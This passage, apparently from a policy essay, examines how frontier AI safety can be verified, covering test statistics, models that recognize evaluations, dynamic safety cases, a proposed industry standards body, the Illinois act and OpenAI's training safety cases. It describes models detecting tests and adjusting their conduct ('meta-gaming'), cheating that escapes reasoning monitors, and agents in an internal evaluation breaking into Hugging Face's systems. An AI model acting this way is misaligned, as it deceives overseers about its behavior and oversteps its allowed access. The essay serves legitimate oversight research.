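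Measures of general capability have a different problem because they can be hard to compare and verify. In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

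#### Results that vary between runs

A model may behave well in one run and badly in the next, whereas a server's login limit is the same each time a scanner reads it. Suppose a model behaves badly in 5 percent of runs. A test of 20 runs will show no failures 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). If the developer is allowed to run the test three times and report only the best result, the chance of reporting no failures rises to 74 percent.

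More runs help, but perhaps less than people expect. At the 95 percent confidence level, the payroll assistant's 300 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 percent. At that rate, 100,000 sessions a month would produce 1,000 attempts instead of the ten assumed earlier. A rule about behavior should therefore specify the number of runs and require the developer to report all of them, including those from abandoned tests.

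#### Models that recognize tests

An AI model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Servers don't change their behavior when a scanner is running, although the company that operates them may tidy up before an inspection.

Suppose the model recognizes 90 percent of the 300 trial runs as tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the other 30 or so runs are then evidence about ordinary use, and the highest failure rate compatible with the clean result rises from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. If the model recognizes every test, the runs provide no evidence about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and repeating the same tests every day wouldn't help.

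In its September guidelines, OpenAI calls on developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set blocking thresholds, The Indian Express reports. The guidelines are meant to catch "meta-gaming", in which a model identifies a test and adjusts its conduct. They are evidence that a leading developer considers this a practical problem, but they don't establish how often it happens.

The rate at which models recognize tests is also hard to measure. A developer can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down, so any measured rate is probably too low. OpenAI similarly notes that cheating is easier to detect when a model states its intention in its reasoning. To avoid training models to hide such thoughts, the September guidelines advise developers not to show the reasoning to automated graders. Reporting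 the measured rate beside every behavioral result would still be useful.

This evidence may also weaken as the models improve. DeepMind's reviewers point out that a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so developers are working to increase some of the abilities that could undermine their safety cases.

### Flagging evidence that has gone stale

Supporters of automation can answer some of these objections. Software can detect that a developer ran its honesty tests on a different version of a model, even if it can't judge whether the model is honest.

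*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open the research question of when and how to update a safety case after deployment. Later that year, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which link claims to measurable indicators so that software can help revise the argument as the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* develops a similar idea, in which safety performance indicators are tied to particular claims and every piece of evidence has a timestamp and automatic links to earlier versions.

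The payroll assistant's file would record the hash of the model used in the 300 trial runs, along with its tools and monitor. In April the deployed model's hash would no longer match the recorded one, and software could mark the trial runs as expired the same minute. Lupo and colleagues have shown that this record-keeping works for one bug-finding agent. They note that their software can reject old or mismatched evidence but can't correct a wrong label in the benchmark that produced it.

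An indicator can also reveal a problem when nobody has changed anything. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, uses data from the road to detect such problems, and a breached indicator may mean that the developer has to revise the safety argument. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ACR Assess-AI, a program that monitors AI for medical imaging across several healthcare facilities. When performance drops or results disagree, clinical administrators can review the cases.

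Both fields have frequent small errors that people can recognize, for example when a radiologist looks at a scan again. But a frontier model might cause no severe harm for a year and then cause a lot, and an indicator based on past harm would stay at zero until then. Near misses are a better indicator if the developer notices and counts them.

Someone also has to act when software flags a safety argument as out of date. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months over three calendar months, while OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra soon after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, software could flag an argument within a second, but reviewers would finish reviewing the new argument after the next model had come out. The flag makes little difference if the old model or its replacement keeps running in the meantime.

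Some developers' rules are vague about when to update a safety case. Under one framework examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The evaluators asked what would make an update necessary and scored that part of the framework 23 percent. DeepMind relies on regular tests, according to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next test will also stay below it. This reliance on scheduled tests resembles the old federal approvals with their fixed dates.

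*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for neglecting maintenance over a system's life. Dynamic safety cases would improve this, but they can show that evidence is current without showing that it was good.

### Whether to standardize now

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to start work in late 2026 or early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they modeled it on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that the new body would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors.

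The case for setting common standards early is that developers currently choose their own measures, so customers can't compare one developer with another. OpenAI also argues that common standards would let a cautious company keep developing more capable models without falling behind less cautious ones. This is fair, because OpenAI's own pauses in training gave competitors time to catch up.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta wants each company to take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Other critics fear that the new body will create a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open-source models, who may have little say in the standards. Its founders would write rules that smaller competitors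 might later have to follow.

A weak measure can also be hard to remove once auditors have learned to check it. The tax standard described earlier still required regular password changes after research showed they could do harm. If an AI standard adopted today's behavior tests, a developer could keep passing them long after its models had learned to recognize the tests.

It seems reasonable to standardize records now and leave measures of behavior provisional. Developers could agree on how to identify a model version, report an incident, describe a tool's permissions and state the number of test runs without agreeing on what makes a model honest. These records would stay useful if a better behavior test appeared. A standard for the behavior test could have an expiry date, so that someone would have to justify renewing it.

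### Laws and commitments that could use these methods

#### Illinois

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to make large frontier developers pay for a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party. It covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

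Under the Illinois act, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and have no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They examine whether the developer substantially complies with the act and assess the developer's internal controls. The configuration checks would fit naturally into this audit, and an auditor could rerun a sample of them. But the developer still hires the auditor, which has caused problems in FedRAMP.

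According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act requires developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks. A developer could therefore promise very little and still get an excellent audit result. A yearly audit is also slow to find faults that no other check catches.

The act does require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. April's training might trigger this requirement, but it's doubtful that the bank tool would, and the cheaper monitor probably wouldn't count as a modification of the model.

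Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. A fine of that size is unlikely to stop a release that the company expects to be very profitable.

#### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives providers of the most powerful models a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitments under EU rules. OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

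These triggers fit the payroll example better than the Illinois triggers do. They would cover April's training if it changed the model's capabilities, and the bank tool if it increased the risk. Blockport mentions no trigger for a weaker safeguard, so an explicit one would be worth adding.

The commitments also cover only some internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. The July agents were running in an internal evaluation when they got into Hugging Face's systems, so rules that begin at external release would come too late for an incident like that.

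#### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. Of all these arrangements, this one does the most to give outsiders direct access to evidence. An evaluator with a staff account could query the real logs, plant a harmless fault outside working hours, or find out that the company had switched monitors without announcing it.

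Access doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything, however. An evaluator who finds an open path from a sandbox to the internet needs somewhere to report it and a rule for what happens next. The commitment is also voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably withdraw it. Much would depend on who pays the evaluators and whether they may publish what they find.

#### Safety cases before training continues

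OpenAI's September guidelines go furthest in attaching consequences to failed checks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

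Under the guidelines, someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run.

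The dissent report is an especially good idea because it gives somebody the job of arguing that the whole case is wrong, while federal packages mostly consist of a provider's claims and an assessor's response to them. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and connected them to Control Room, so a research job that uses models as agents now needs a safety case before it can get any output.

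But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they would not apply to a cheaper monitor on a payroll assistant. OpenAI's later proposal for capability thresholds could extend to release, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
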